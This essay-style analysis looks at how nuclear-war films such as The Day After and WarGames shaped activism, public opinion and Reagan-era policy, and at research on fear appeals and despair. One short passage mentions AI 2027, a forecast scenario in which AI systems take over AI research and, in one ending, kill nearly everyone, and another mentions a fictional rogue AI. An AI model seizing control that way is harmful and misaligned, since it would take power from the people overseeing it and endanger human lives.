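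The organisers worried about looking like radicals. When a rumour spread that the White House was pressing ABC to cancel the film, one member proposed a letter-writing campaign but wanted the letters to come from individual citizens, not "peaceniks". Theo Brown, deputy director of the group Ground Zero, suggested in September that every event display the American flag.

The campaign centred on viewing parties. Organisers hoped people would invite friends and neighbours to watch together and talk afterwards, and Brown wanted a special focus on churches, schools and colleges. Viewing parties had two advantages over rallies. People who would never go to a political meeting might accept a neighbour's invitation, and an activist would be in the room when the film ended.

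Ground Zero, the Freeze and others sent out kits with instructions for running information tables and canvassing neighbourhoods, and a discussion guide based on material that ABC had produced with a non-profit group interested in spiritual education. The guide's questions were oddly mild for a campaign, such as which book, film or song had most shaped people's views on nuclear war, and whether Americans worried about too many things that never happen. Another was whether viewers had practical skills useful in a crisis, which comes close to civil defence. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley called the kits "nuclear war prevention kits" and joked that he would report the senders for fraud unless his came with a missile.

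Viewers watching alone needed another way to reach the campaign. The leaders of the Freeze and SANE insisted that local advertisements carry the telephone numbers of local organisers as well as a national number, so that worried callers would reach someone nearby. A new group, the 800-NUCLEAR Project, tried to reach the national audience. It licensed a toll-free number from a businessman who had secured it as an investment, and planned to advertise it during the film. In late September the group learned that ABC would not run the advertisement during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

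The 48 hours mattered because viewers were likely to be most upset then, and the anxiety that Daniel and colleagues measured had faded within 72 hours. Because of the refusal, anyone without a local organiser's number had to find one themselves before the feeling wore off.

ABC had commercial reasons to be careful. The Moral Majority, a conservative Christian group, was threatening to boycott the film's advertisers, and the network kept their names secret and reportedly sold the advertising time for less than it had first asked. Underwood (2011), in *The Apocalypse will be Televised*, argues that the networks wanted nuclear dramas to attract viewers of all political views and so avoided any consistent interpretation of the issue. The script fits that argument, since the filmmakers dropped a reference to the American missiles going to Europe and no character says whether they are for or against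 nuclear weapons.

On the night of the broadcast, more than 500 people attended a candlelit vigil at the war memorial in Lawrence, Kansas, the university town where much of the film is set. Let Lawrence Live, a local group formed because of the film, organised it. Kansas City also held a vigil, and the next day the wife of Missouri's governor appeared at a luncheon for women there. The mayor of Lawrence offered his town for disarmament talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov, but neither government accepted. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast.

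### What the campaign gained

Crisis hotlines stayed mostly quiet, although psychiatrists had expected panic and some doctors had cleared their diaries for the following day. "It seems people had a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one," one Washington operator said. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, mostly in favour of the film, or one for every 80,000 to 100,000 viewers.

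Support for a freeze did not change in the polls, but a poll could miss even a large number of new recruits. If one viewer in a thousand had joined a freeze group, the movement would have gained at least 80,000 members, as many as CND had in a good year. A national poll of 1,500 people would have reached about one of them. Contact with antinuclear groups is a better test of recruitment, and Crossen and colleagues saw no sign of a surge there.

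The activists were more optimistic about the film's effect. A paper by Physicians for Social Responsibility claimed that more people wanted to learn about the issue and find out how to help, but cited no research. Tina Krasover of the Nurses Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control predicted that the film would be "the B.C. and A.D. of the movement". Overpeck writes that many viewers acted on their beliefs by marching or joining freeze organisations, but he gives no membership figures. He concludes that the film "motivated popular action, if not political change". But the action he describes came largely from people who were already active, and he accepts that it has to be seen in light of a movement that predated the film.

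Part of the difficulty was timing. In 1982 the movement could ask frightened people to vote for a freeze in a state referendum or to press a member of Congress before a close vote. By the time of the broadcast, Congress had finished considering the freeze. Activists could still invite people to meetings, but there was no upcoming vote for newcomers to influence.

Carl Sagan had the same problem when he described nuclear winter in *Parade* that October. Powell notes that the article included a box headed "Something you can do", which suggested writing one letter to Reagan and another to Andropov, and that the magazine promised to deliver them. Powell finds a "striking dissonance" between the size of the disaster and the size of the remedy, and thinks it reminded readers that Reagan and Andropov held the power.

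The movement had also already recruited the people who were easiest to recruit. For three years, when fear of war was at its height, leaflets, sermons, rallies and newspaper articles had prompted anyone whom the thought of nuclear war could move to join a group. Those who remained in November 1983 were mostly people who agreed with a freeze but had other priorities, people who disagreed with it, and people who thought it pointless. *The Day After* reminded the first group of the issue, but reminders work best when people have something to do, and the next national occasion for action was the presidential election of 1984. Walter Mondale ran in support of a freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states, in a year when a growing economy was helping Reagan.

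## Presidents and officials as the audience

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if someone with the power to change policy sees it. Admirers of *The Day After* often say this happened with Ronald Reagan, who saw it six weeks before the public did. Officials have mostly worried about how nuclear films might affect public opinion, and several governments have tried to limit that effect.

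### Reagan and The Day After

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983. In his *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "powerfully done" and wrote that it had "left me greatly depressed". He could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes", but his own reaction was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". That was already his policy, so the film upset him but did not lead him to a new conclusion.

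By the time ABC broadcast the film, Reagan was also thinking about Soviet fears and American war plans. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), for 18 November, he described talking with George Shultz, his secretary of state, about setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do so. On the same day, his defence secretary and his top general briefed him on the complete American plan for a nuclear war. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience".

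Two days after the broadcast, Reagan told reporters that the film was "well-handled" but "didn't say anything we didn't already know". He thought his administration was already doing everything possible to prevent a nuclear war. The new American missiles went to West Germany that week, as planned. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy".

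The case that the ABC film influenced Reagan rests on what people said later. In his 1990 memoir, Reagan wrote that the events in the war-plan briefing resembled those in the film, and that some people at the Pentagon still claimed a nuclear war was "winnable". The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls the film a turning point for foreign policy and notes that shortly after seeing it, Reagan gave a speech about his dream of a world without nuclear weapons. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, makes a stronger claim in the Television Academy's *Forty Years After* (2023). He had hoped the film would cost Reagan a second term, and now says he did something better when he "changed his mind".

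Some of the supporting stories are weak. Meyer says Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, told him the only time he saw Reagan upset was after the film. But Morris did not become the official biographer until 1985, so he was probably repeating what he had read or heard. The Nation reports that the administration sent Meyer a telegram after the 1986 Reykjavik summit saying his film had played a part. It gives no source, and Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth that grew out of a friend's letter.

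The larger difficulty is that Reagan held most of the relevant views before he saw the film.

| Subject | Before 10 October 1983 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone could win a nuclear war | Said in April 1982 that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Repeated this in January 1984, and in a joint statement with Gorbachev in November 1985 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Proposed in November 1981 that both sides give them up | Sent American missiles to Europe in November 1983; signed the treaty scrapping both sides' missiles in December 1987 |
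| Missile defence | Announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), research into shooting down missiles, in March 1983 | Had the research speeded up |
| Talks with Moscow | Shultz was already pressing for more dialogue | Gave a conciliatory speech in January 1984; met Gorbachev in 1985 |

The 1987 treaty therefore did roughly what Reagan had proposed two years before the film. The table may make him look more consistent than his government was. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials called the 1981 offer cynical, because Moscow was sure to refuse to remove 1,100 missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy any. But the offer was also a response to the protests, so public pressure came before the film.

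### The turn of 1984

The political scientist Beth Fischer makes the most serious argument that *The Day After* helped to change policy. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* summarises her view that Reagan began to drop his hard-line language by January 1984 because he had realised that a confrontation with Moscow could get out of control. Fischer names three causes: the shooting down of the Korean airliner, *The Day After* and the Able Archer exercise. Her dates rule out the popular explanation that Gorbachev caused the change, because he did not come to power until March 1985.

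According to the encyclopedia, Reagan's views on the Soviet Union were more mixed than Fischer allows. The State Department's official history of the period also describes Shultz and others pushing for dialogue throughout 1983, despite the dispute over the missiles. Reagan was also about to run for re-election, which gave him a reason to sound less alarming. If policy was already changing, the film could at most have sped up the change.

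Able Archer is also a doubtful cause. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, and Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, treats the near-war of November 1983 as a myth. An official editorial note in the National Security Archive's *Foreign Relations 1981–1988 Volume IV* attributes some of the alarm to Soviet propaganda that the new missiles might lead to a conflict. Whether or not the Soviets had come close to attacking, Reagan could still have changed course because he believed they were afraid, and his diary shows that he did believe it. The diary also places the film, the war-plan briefing and his worry about Soviet fears within six weeks of one another, so nobody can now say how much each contributed.

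A softer tone did not produce a treaty. The administration spent 1984 trying to restart the talks that the Soviets had left, and The Nation, which praised the film, says that Reagan and Shultz made little progress until Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to destroy all their nuclear weapons, but they failed because Gorbachev wanted strict limits on SDI and Reagan refused. The treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting on those limits as a condition for removing the intermediate-range missiles.

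Overpeck takes from the memoir that Reagan sped up SDI research because *The Day After*, and the discovery that officers on both sides thought a nuclear war winnable, made missile defence seem the best hope. If that is right, the most direct effect claimed for the film was to strengthen his attachment to the programme that blocked the agreement at Reykjavik. This is awkward for the film's admirers, and Meyer had certainly not intended it.

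### WarGames and the computer directive

Reagan's response to another film he watched at Camp David that year is better documented. In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war, that Reagan saw it on Saturday 4 June 1983 and was still thinking about it the following Wednesday, at a meeting with cabinet members, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress about a new missile. He put down his index cards, described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

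Vessey took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed. On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that put the NSA in charge of protecting the country's computer systems.

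The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a draft of the directive with a routing sheet dated 7 September, fits Kaplan's account but does not confirm it. A member of the National Security Council staff had assembled a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The new draft added computers, which the CIA officer who wrote the sheet said "significantly changes the scope". Neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film or the president's question.

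The NSA also had its own reasons for wanting the directive. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a collection of documents from an American privacy group, quotes a later NSA memo saying that the agency had "engineered" NSDD-145 through the administration to gain responsibility for the security of government systems. Both accounts can be true, with Reagan's question bringing the subject to the White House's attention and the NSA shaping the directive to gain more authority.

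Kaplan traces the plausibility of *WarGames* to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around in it. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the military research network that came before the internet, asked his superiors not to burden the project with security. In 1980 the film's screenwriters were wondering whether an outsider could really reach a military computer by telephone, and RAND's press office sent them to Ware. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a line open. His warning reached a president through the film, sixteen years after he first gave it.

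*WarGames* probably affected policy more than *The Day After* because it raised a question that Reagan could not answer himself and that a general could answer in a week. The government also had no settled policy on hackers for him to defend. He already had a policy on nuclear war, along with a large weapons budget and allies who had promised to accept American missiles, so he could easily fit a frightening film into what he already believed.

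According to Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions*, members of Congress also watched *WarGames* while they were developing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. They had a real example too, from the summer of 1983, when investigators caught a group of young people from Milwaukee breaking into computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

Congress was less happy with Reagan's directive. The NSA was forbidden to spy on Americans, and civil liberties advocates did not want it supervising their computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 returned oversight of civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards. Kaplan says the subject then disappeared from high-level politics, and that when hackers began breaking into government networks under President Clinton, senior officials who did not remember the directive were shocked at how vulnerable the country was.

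### Films that governments tried to contain

Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach* in December 1959, shortly before the film opened in cities around the world, including Moscow. The head of civil defence thought its hopelessness would undermine his efforts to get Americans to prepare. The State Department and the US Information Agency sent American officials abroad guidance on answering questions about the film, including the point that fallout from a war with the weapons of the time would not have killed everyone on earth. Officials also worried that such an emotional film would make audiences want sweeping disarmament instead of the negotiated, verified agreements the government favoured.

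In 1965 the BBC screened *The War Game*, Peter Watkins's mock documentary about a nuclear attack on Britain, for officials from Whitehall and the armed forces before announcing whether it would broadcast the film. The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had been the government's most senior civil servant. In September, before the screening, he wrote to his successor in that job that showing the film might well affect public attitudes towards the nuclear deterrent. In November the BBC announced that the film was too horrifying to broadcast and that the decision was its own. Watkins blamed political pressure. Surviving letters show that the BBC asked for the government's views, which is reason to doubt that horror was the only consideration, but no minister is known to have ordered the ban.

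After deciding not to broadcast *The War Game*, the BBC allowed showings in cinemas and to private groups from 1966, and the film won an Academy Award for best documentary. Branches of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament showed it in halls for years, and could advertise it as the film the BBC would not let people see. But the ban kept most of the public from seeing it. A broadcast would have reached millions of people who were not already worried about nuclear war, unlike most of those who went to a peace group's film night. The BBC showed the film in 1985, a year after *Threads* had dealt with much the same subject.

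The government tried to influence the script of *The Day After*, but Reagan's aides could not stop ABC from airing the film. The director, Nicholas Meyer, and his producers lost the use of military equipment when they refused to show the Soviet Union firing first. Overpeck says the demand came from the Defense Department, while the Television Academy's article attributes it to the White House.

Hopkins, the White House aide who previewed the film in November, proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before it. He reasoned that Reagan could reach nearly everyone about to watch, whereas a speech earlier in the week might enlarge the film's audience. In the draft speech, Reagan was to warn viewers not to let horror turn into "feelings of helplessness or despair", and to argue that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze because thousands of warheads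 would remain. Hopkins also urged that Reagan see the film if he had not already, apparently unaware that the president had watched it more than three weeks before.

In a draft article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Hopkins advised conservatives not to mock the film's clumsy dialogue or disjointed plot, attack ABC, complain about bias, deny that a nuclear war was possible or argue about how severe its effects would be. He thought this would make them look petty beside the film. He wanted them to concede that nobody could win a nuclear war and then shift the argument to how to prevent one. He also rewrote the plot so that a unilateral American freeze emboldened the Soviet Union and led to the same war.

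The administration followed the strategy, though Reagan did not give the speech. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda and that "we're going to take it over" by saying it showed why his policies had to continue. Shultz said much the same on ABC straight after the film. Reagan's approval rose slightly afterwards, so the plan may have worked.

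The Pentagon disputed the accuracy of Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* when Netflix released it in October 2025. In the film, someone launches a single missile at Chicago, American interceptors fail to stop it, and an official puts their chance of success at 61%. In an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg, the Missile Defense Agency told Pentagon leaders that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. The agency counted only the four tests since 2014. The film's figure is closer to the full record since 1999, which is 12 hits in 21 tests, or 57%. If the true chance of a hit were 61%, four hits in a row would happen about one time in seven (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14), so the agency's perfect score does not refute the film. Hopkins had warned against this kind of reply, and it gave reporters another reason to write about the film.

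### Biden, Vance and artificial intelligence

President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies building the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine at the start. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

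Newspapers enjoyed the story, but Reed did not say that the film had caused the order. Biden had dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out, and the companies agreed to voluntary commitments that July. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how AI can clone a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Voice cloning threatens a politician more directly than the film's sunken submarine does. The film seems to have been one more prompt to a president whose staff were already writing the policy. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

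In May 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by a group of forecasters in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. Vance said he worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance replied that he did not know, because China might carry on.

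## When fear leads to action and when it leads to despair

If a film frightened Reagan, he could summon his generals or change a speech. Other viewers of *The Day After* had no such power. Powell describes campaigners who worried that despair would keep viewers from joining a movement, and conservatives who worried that it would keep them from standing up to the Soviet Union. Psychologists were already trying to find out when fear makes people act and when it makes them give up.

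### Worried students and hopeless ones

The best evidence comes from Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of American high school seniors. Between 1976 and 1982 it covered more than 16,000 seniors a year from about 130 schools. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) gives the wording of the questions. One asked how often students worried about various national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. Another asked whether they agreed that "nuclear or biological annihilation will probably be the fate of all mankind" within their lifetimes. A third asked whether the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

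| Answer | 1976 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Boys who worried often about nuclear war | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who never worried about it | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who agreed or mostly agreed that annihilation was probable | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who agreed or mostly agreed that annihilation was probable | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The share of boys who worried often more than quadrupled in six years. Pessimism rose more slowly, and most seniors in 1982 still agreed that the human race would survive.

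In 1986, Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman published an analysis of the surveys for 1975 to 1984. They measured nuclear concern by how often students worried about nuclear war. They counted students as high in nuclear despair if they thought annihilation likely and doubted that the human race would survive. Concern and despair were uncorrelated, so students who often worried were about as likely to despair as those who seldom did.

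Concerned students were more interested in government and social issues and more inclined to take part in politics. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, which draws on the same surveys, also reports that they felt more able to influence politics and were more likely to oppose unilateral disarmament. Despairing students had little interest in government and distrusted political institutions. They were also more likely to feel worthless, cut off from their communities and dissatisfied with life.

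The distinction between concern and despair helps explain why earlier studies of "nuclear anxiety" disagreed. One study in Fiske's review linked anxiety about nuclear war with drug use and low self-esteem. But Beardslee describes a 1983 survey of 913 Californian students in which the most worried had higher self-esteem, talked more with their parents about nuclear war and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. A questionnaire that mixes concern with despair could produce either result, depending on which one its questions mainly measure.

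Studies in other countries also linked worry with the belief that one can make a difference. In a Finnish survey of 6,851 young people, those who felt confident they could help prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, students who felt afraid every day were more likely than the others to think they could influence politics, and those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness.

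These are correlations, so they do not show that fear produced either the political interest or the alienation. Students who already felt worthless may have found the end of the world easier to believe in. Students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46% of black seniors expected annihilation compared with 34% of white seniors. If students judged humanity's prospects partly by their own, some viewers of a film about nuclear war would already have been in despair before they saw it.

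Some people who thought nuclear war could not be prevented did not withdraw. Fiske cites a study that identified these "altruistic fatalists", who believed they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime and reported little anxiety.

*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* reports that over the decade young people tended to decide that nuclear war was not imminent, rather than become fatalistic about it. It concludes that campaigners might change more minds by arguing that a war could happen soon than by describing how terrible it would be, as *The Day After* had done.

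### Why most Americans did nothing

Fiske's review found that adults mostly imagined nuclear war in the abstract. They described total destruction and ruined buildings more than injured people, while survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human misery. The adults reported fear when interviewers asked about it but seldom worried otherwise. These answers varied little with age, sex, education or income.

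Antinuclear activists held opinions fairly similar to other people's, but they thought about nuclear war more often, for several minutes a day, and pictured it in more detail, such as people screaming or miles of rubble. They also believed that citizens working together could make nuclear war less likely. Survivalists' remedy was to build shelters and store food.

| Group | Could citizens help prevent a nuclear war? | Would they survive one? | What they did |
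|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans | No | No | Told pollsters that they favoured a freeze |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Wrote to Congress, gave money, joined groups |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Prepared shelters, supplies and evacuation plans |

Survivalists thought nuclear war fairly likely but did not report much worry about it. Antinuclear activists often reported more worry and less hopelessness than other people. This pattern suggests that people act when they believe in a remedy, but it does not show that the belief comes first. Someone who joins a group because a friend asks may come to believe in its methods afterwards.

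Fiske disagreed with the many observers who thought it irrational to expect to die in a nuclear war and do nothing about it. She argued that staying at home is a reasonable response to a terrible danger if one person's activism makes no difference. She added that nobody knew whether citizens could affect the risk, and that informed people disagreed about it.

Her defence is strongest for people who think only of their own survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign of a million people could cut a one-in-three chance of war by a tenth, and that each member contributes equally. Each member would then reduce the risk by about one in 30 million, which is too little to justify an evening at a meeting just to protect their own life. But if the war would kill 200 million Americans, the same contribution would save about seven lives on average. On those assumptions, joining makes sense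 for someone who cares about strangers. The argument for joining fails if the campaign has no chance of success, and most people believed it had none.

### Psychic numbing

Robert Jay Lifton based the idea of psychic numbing on his studies of Hiroshima survivors, many of whom told him they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion. He thought numbing also kept people living under the threat of nuclear war from acting.

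Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti applied the idea to the peace movement in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986). They thought few Americans were still apathetic by the mid-1980s, after Reagan's rhetoric, warnings of nuclear winter and years of protest. They quoted a Hollywood taxi driver who, when a researcher asked what part the bomb played in his life, replied, "What role did the sword have in the life of Damocles?" Yet adults who took no action reported little fear. Sandman and Valenti inferred that these people were working hard not to feel it, which used up the energy they needed to act.

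Numbing has been compared to a strong medicine that is useful in small doses. Helen Caldicott, whose speeches recruited thousands of activists, said that most of the time she did not think about nuclear war, but made cakes and sewed for her children. She could hardly have kept campaigning without some ability to put the subject aside.

The problem with psychic numbing is that it can explain almost any answer, since people who say they are not afraid can be called numb. Fiske warned of a "false consensus" effect, in which psychologists who think about nuclear war every day assume that everyone else feels the same urgency deep down. Some therapists did report patients with deep fears of nuclear war, but people who seek out a therapist known as a peace activist are not typical. Most people pay little attention to politics, so their silence about nuclear weapons needs no special explanation.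 Boyer's objection about the timing of nuclear fear also still stands.

The reaction to *The Day After* supports Fiske more than Lifton. After the film, people were far less likely to say that they put nuclear war out of their minds, whereas numbed people would have turned away from the subject. The film's effect on salience lasted only a few weeks. This is how people behave when reminded of a danger they had not been thinking about. More recently, *Understanding Americans' perceptions of nuclear weapons risk* found in two surveys of more than 1,500 people that most do not think about nuclear weapons risk, even though some experts consider an attack more likely now than at the height of the Cold War.

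### How a frightening message might work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them. In 1953, researchers gave schoolchildren lectures about brushing their teeth, and a frightening one that mentioned cancer worked less well than a mild one. For years, textbooks cited this study as evidence that too much fear makes people shut out a message. But later experiments mostly found that more frightening messages persuaded people more, as Sandman and Valenti acknowledged.

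The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983, according to *Protection Motivation Theory*, a university guide. It treats fear as less important than the judgements people make about a danger and about what they could do. In the revised version, the judgements are roughly these:

- Threat = how severe the danger is + how likely it is − the rewards of carrying on as before
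- Coping = how well the remedy works + how able the person feels to carry it out − what the remedy costs

People are most motivated to protect themselves when they feel seriously threatened and also believe they can do something about it. Smokers, for instance, may believe that lung cancer is deadly and that stopping would prevent it, but carry on because they doubt that they can stop. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 student smokers invented essays that varied how severe and how likely illness seemed, how well stopping would prevent it, and how able the reader was to stop. Students were more inclined to stop when the essay made illness seem likely and stopping seem effective. The results also supported adding people's confidence in their own ability to protection motivation theory, whose 1975 version had left it out.

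The communication researcher Kim Witte put more emphasis on fear itself in her extended parallel process model of 1992. In this model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If they decide it isn't serious or couldn't affect them, they ignore the message. Otherwise, they become afraid and ask whether they can do anything about the threat. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger, which Witte calls danger control. If they think they can't, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or attacking the messenger, which Witte calls fear control. Joking about the danger can also reduce fear.

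The table applies Witte's model to four imaginary leaflets in a state that is about to vote on a nuclear freeze.

| | The leaflet explains how to vote for the freeze and why it would help | The leaflet offers no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **It shows what one warhead would do to the reader's town** | Readers are frightened and see a way to reduce the danger, so many vote | Readers are frightened and see no way out, so they throw the leaflet away or call it propaganda |
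| **It mentions the arms race briefly** | Readers know what to do but feel no urgency, so few bother | Readers take little notice |

Researchers disagree most about how people respond to a frightening leaflet that offers no remedy. Suppose that 10% of people who received a mild leaflet without a remedy would later go to a meeting. If fear always helps a little, a frightening version might raise the figure to 12%. If fear helps only when people have a remedy, the figure would stay at 10%. If fear backfires without a remedy, the figure might fall to 7%. A film-maker who wants to frighten people about a danger they can't control needs to know which of these is right.

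### What the experiments found

The largest review of experiments on frightening messages found no circumstances in which they made things worse. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who received one would score above the comparison group's average, instead of 50%. Messages worked better when they told people how to deal with the danger, but those that did not still had a small positive effect.

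Other reviewers are more cautious. Witte and Allen found in a 2000 meta-analysis that strong fear appeals with weak advice produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial. In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. In the very few that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, but with so few experiments this result could easily change. Overall, the evidence gives campaigners good reason to include a remedy, but little reason to fear that a message without one will do harm.

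Most of this research concerns health, though, where people can usually protect themselves. A vaccination protects the person who has it whatever the neighbours do, whereas signing a petition against nuclear weapons protects nobody unless many others sign and a government responds. Sandman and Valenti also pointed out that experimenters, for good ethical reasons, rarely tried to frighten people very much. They thought a message that usefully alarms an indifferent audience might only torment an already terrified one.

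Climate change is a closer comparison, because one person cannot stop it. Frantz and colleagues (2024) tested climate messages based on protection motivation theory and found it hard to change people's beliefs about the threat or their ability to reduce it. Even when those beliefs strengthened, people did not reliably become more willing to act.

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan tested these ideas on nuclear war in 1986, using protection motivation theory to predict who would intend to take antinuclear action. Fiske reports that people were more likely to intend to act if they thought that nuclear war was both terrible and likely, that political action worked, and that they were capable of taking it. This supports the theory only as a way to predict intentions, not action.

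In an experiment, McClenney and Neiss (1989) gave people a frightening message about nuclear weapons, a message meant to increase their sense of efficacy, or plain information. The frightening message produced less action among men than either of the others, but it made women more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss suggested that men had learned to respond to fear with a "macho" refusal to show it. Tannenbaum and colleagues later found that fear appeals worked better in audiences with more women, which fits part of this result, but they did not find that men reacted against such appeals.

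In the same experiment, people who showed less denial were more likely to act, so denial seems to matter, even if it is not as widespread as Lifton thought. McClenney and Neiss also studied a film about nuclear war and found that watching it had no significant effect on people's responses to the threat. According to *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, an earlier account of the research, people were more likely to watch the film if they felt they had some control over political events. If other audiences choose similarly, frightening films mostly reach people already inclined to act, and the most hopeless stay away.

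Whether *The Day After* itself drove people to despair is less clear. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people's sense of efficacy had fallen. But Fiske reviewed their early results along with about a dozen other studies and concluded that the film had essentially no effect on people's belief in their own political power, which was low to begin with. She did find that people called an antinuclear telephone number and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

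### What viewers could do

The characters in *The Day After* offered viewers no example to follow. A *Spectator* review complained that in the hours before the attack, nobody in the film thinks to protest or do anything else to prevent it. The discussion programme afterwards gave the government and its critics a chance to suggest what viewers could do.

In the first few minutes of the panel, the presenter, Ted Koppel, mentioned parents who wanted answers for their children and asked George Shultz, "Is there anything that American citizens can do?" (transcript in *Discussion panel held immediately after the broadcast of The Day After*, 2016). Shultz replied that wider public support for reducing the number of weapons would improve the chances of success, and that everyone should be paying attention. Koppel said he had not been asking about paying attention and wanted to know whether people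 could do anything other than support the president's policies. Shultz answered that these were not only the president's policies, since allies and members of Congress had helped to shape them, and Koppel thanked him and moved on.

Shultz had no reason to send viewers to a freeze meeting, because his administration opposed the freeze. But the other guests also gave viewers little to do. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, objected to making policy "by scaring ourselves to death" and asked for proposals instead. Robert McNamara said he could suggest fifteen actions, but the one he explained, reducing the number of warheads on each missile launcher, was for governments to take. When Koppel asked Elie Wiesel, the writer and Holocaust survivor, whether individuals could still do anything, Wiesel spoke about his own fear.

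One audience member raised the nuclear freeze. Another interrupted to ask whether everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze, a point Hopkins had drafted for Reagan. Powell reports that Carl Sagan called the freeze an excellent first step, a fair answer but an uninspiring one for people who had just watched Kansas City burn on screen.

Rogers's theory shows what was wrong with the letters that Sagan had asked readers of *Parade* to send to Reagan and Andropov. Readers would have felt able to write a letter, but few would have believed that it would work. At the conference where Sagan presented nuclear winter to scientists, J. Salatun, an Indonesian member of parliament, said that "all we can do is pray to God". Sagan told him, "you can do a lot more than just pray", but did not say what. In September 1984 he published a second article, *We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter*, whose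 recommendations were all for governments.

Activists had begun to notice this problem in their own meetings. Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, said in 1984 that the time had passed for speeches about what a bomb would do to the listeners' town. Somebody had interrupted one such speech to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" Sandman and Valenti recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and asking people to take a small step first. They noted that people were more likely to read a leaflet after signing a petition than before, perhaps because they then wanted reasons for what they had done.

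They also thought that the freeze attracted millions of people in 1982 because it offered credible hope, and that by 1985 many of them could no longer believe in it. A campaign cannot make people confident in a remedy that has stopped working by describing it more clearly.

### Dystopian fiction and rebellion

Many critics assume that grim stories about the future make people passive. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by the political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reports three experiments that tested this. Some participants read and watched excerpts from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two series in which young people rebel against cruel governments. Others were given no story or, in later experiments, watched violent action films set in the ordinary world or news footage of real protests.

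The dystopian stories made people more willing to say that radical action, such as violent protest or armed rebellion, could be justified. In one experiment the difference was about eight percentage points. The violent films and the news footage did not have the same effect, so violence alone does not explain the result. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in government or their sense of political efficacy.

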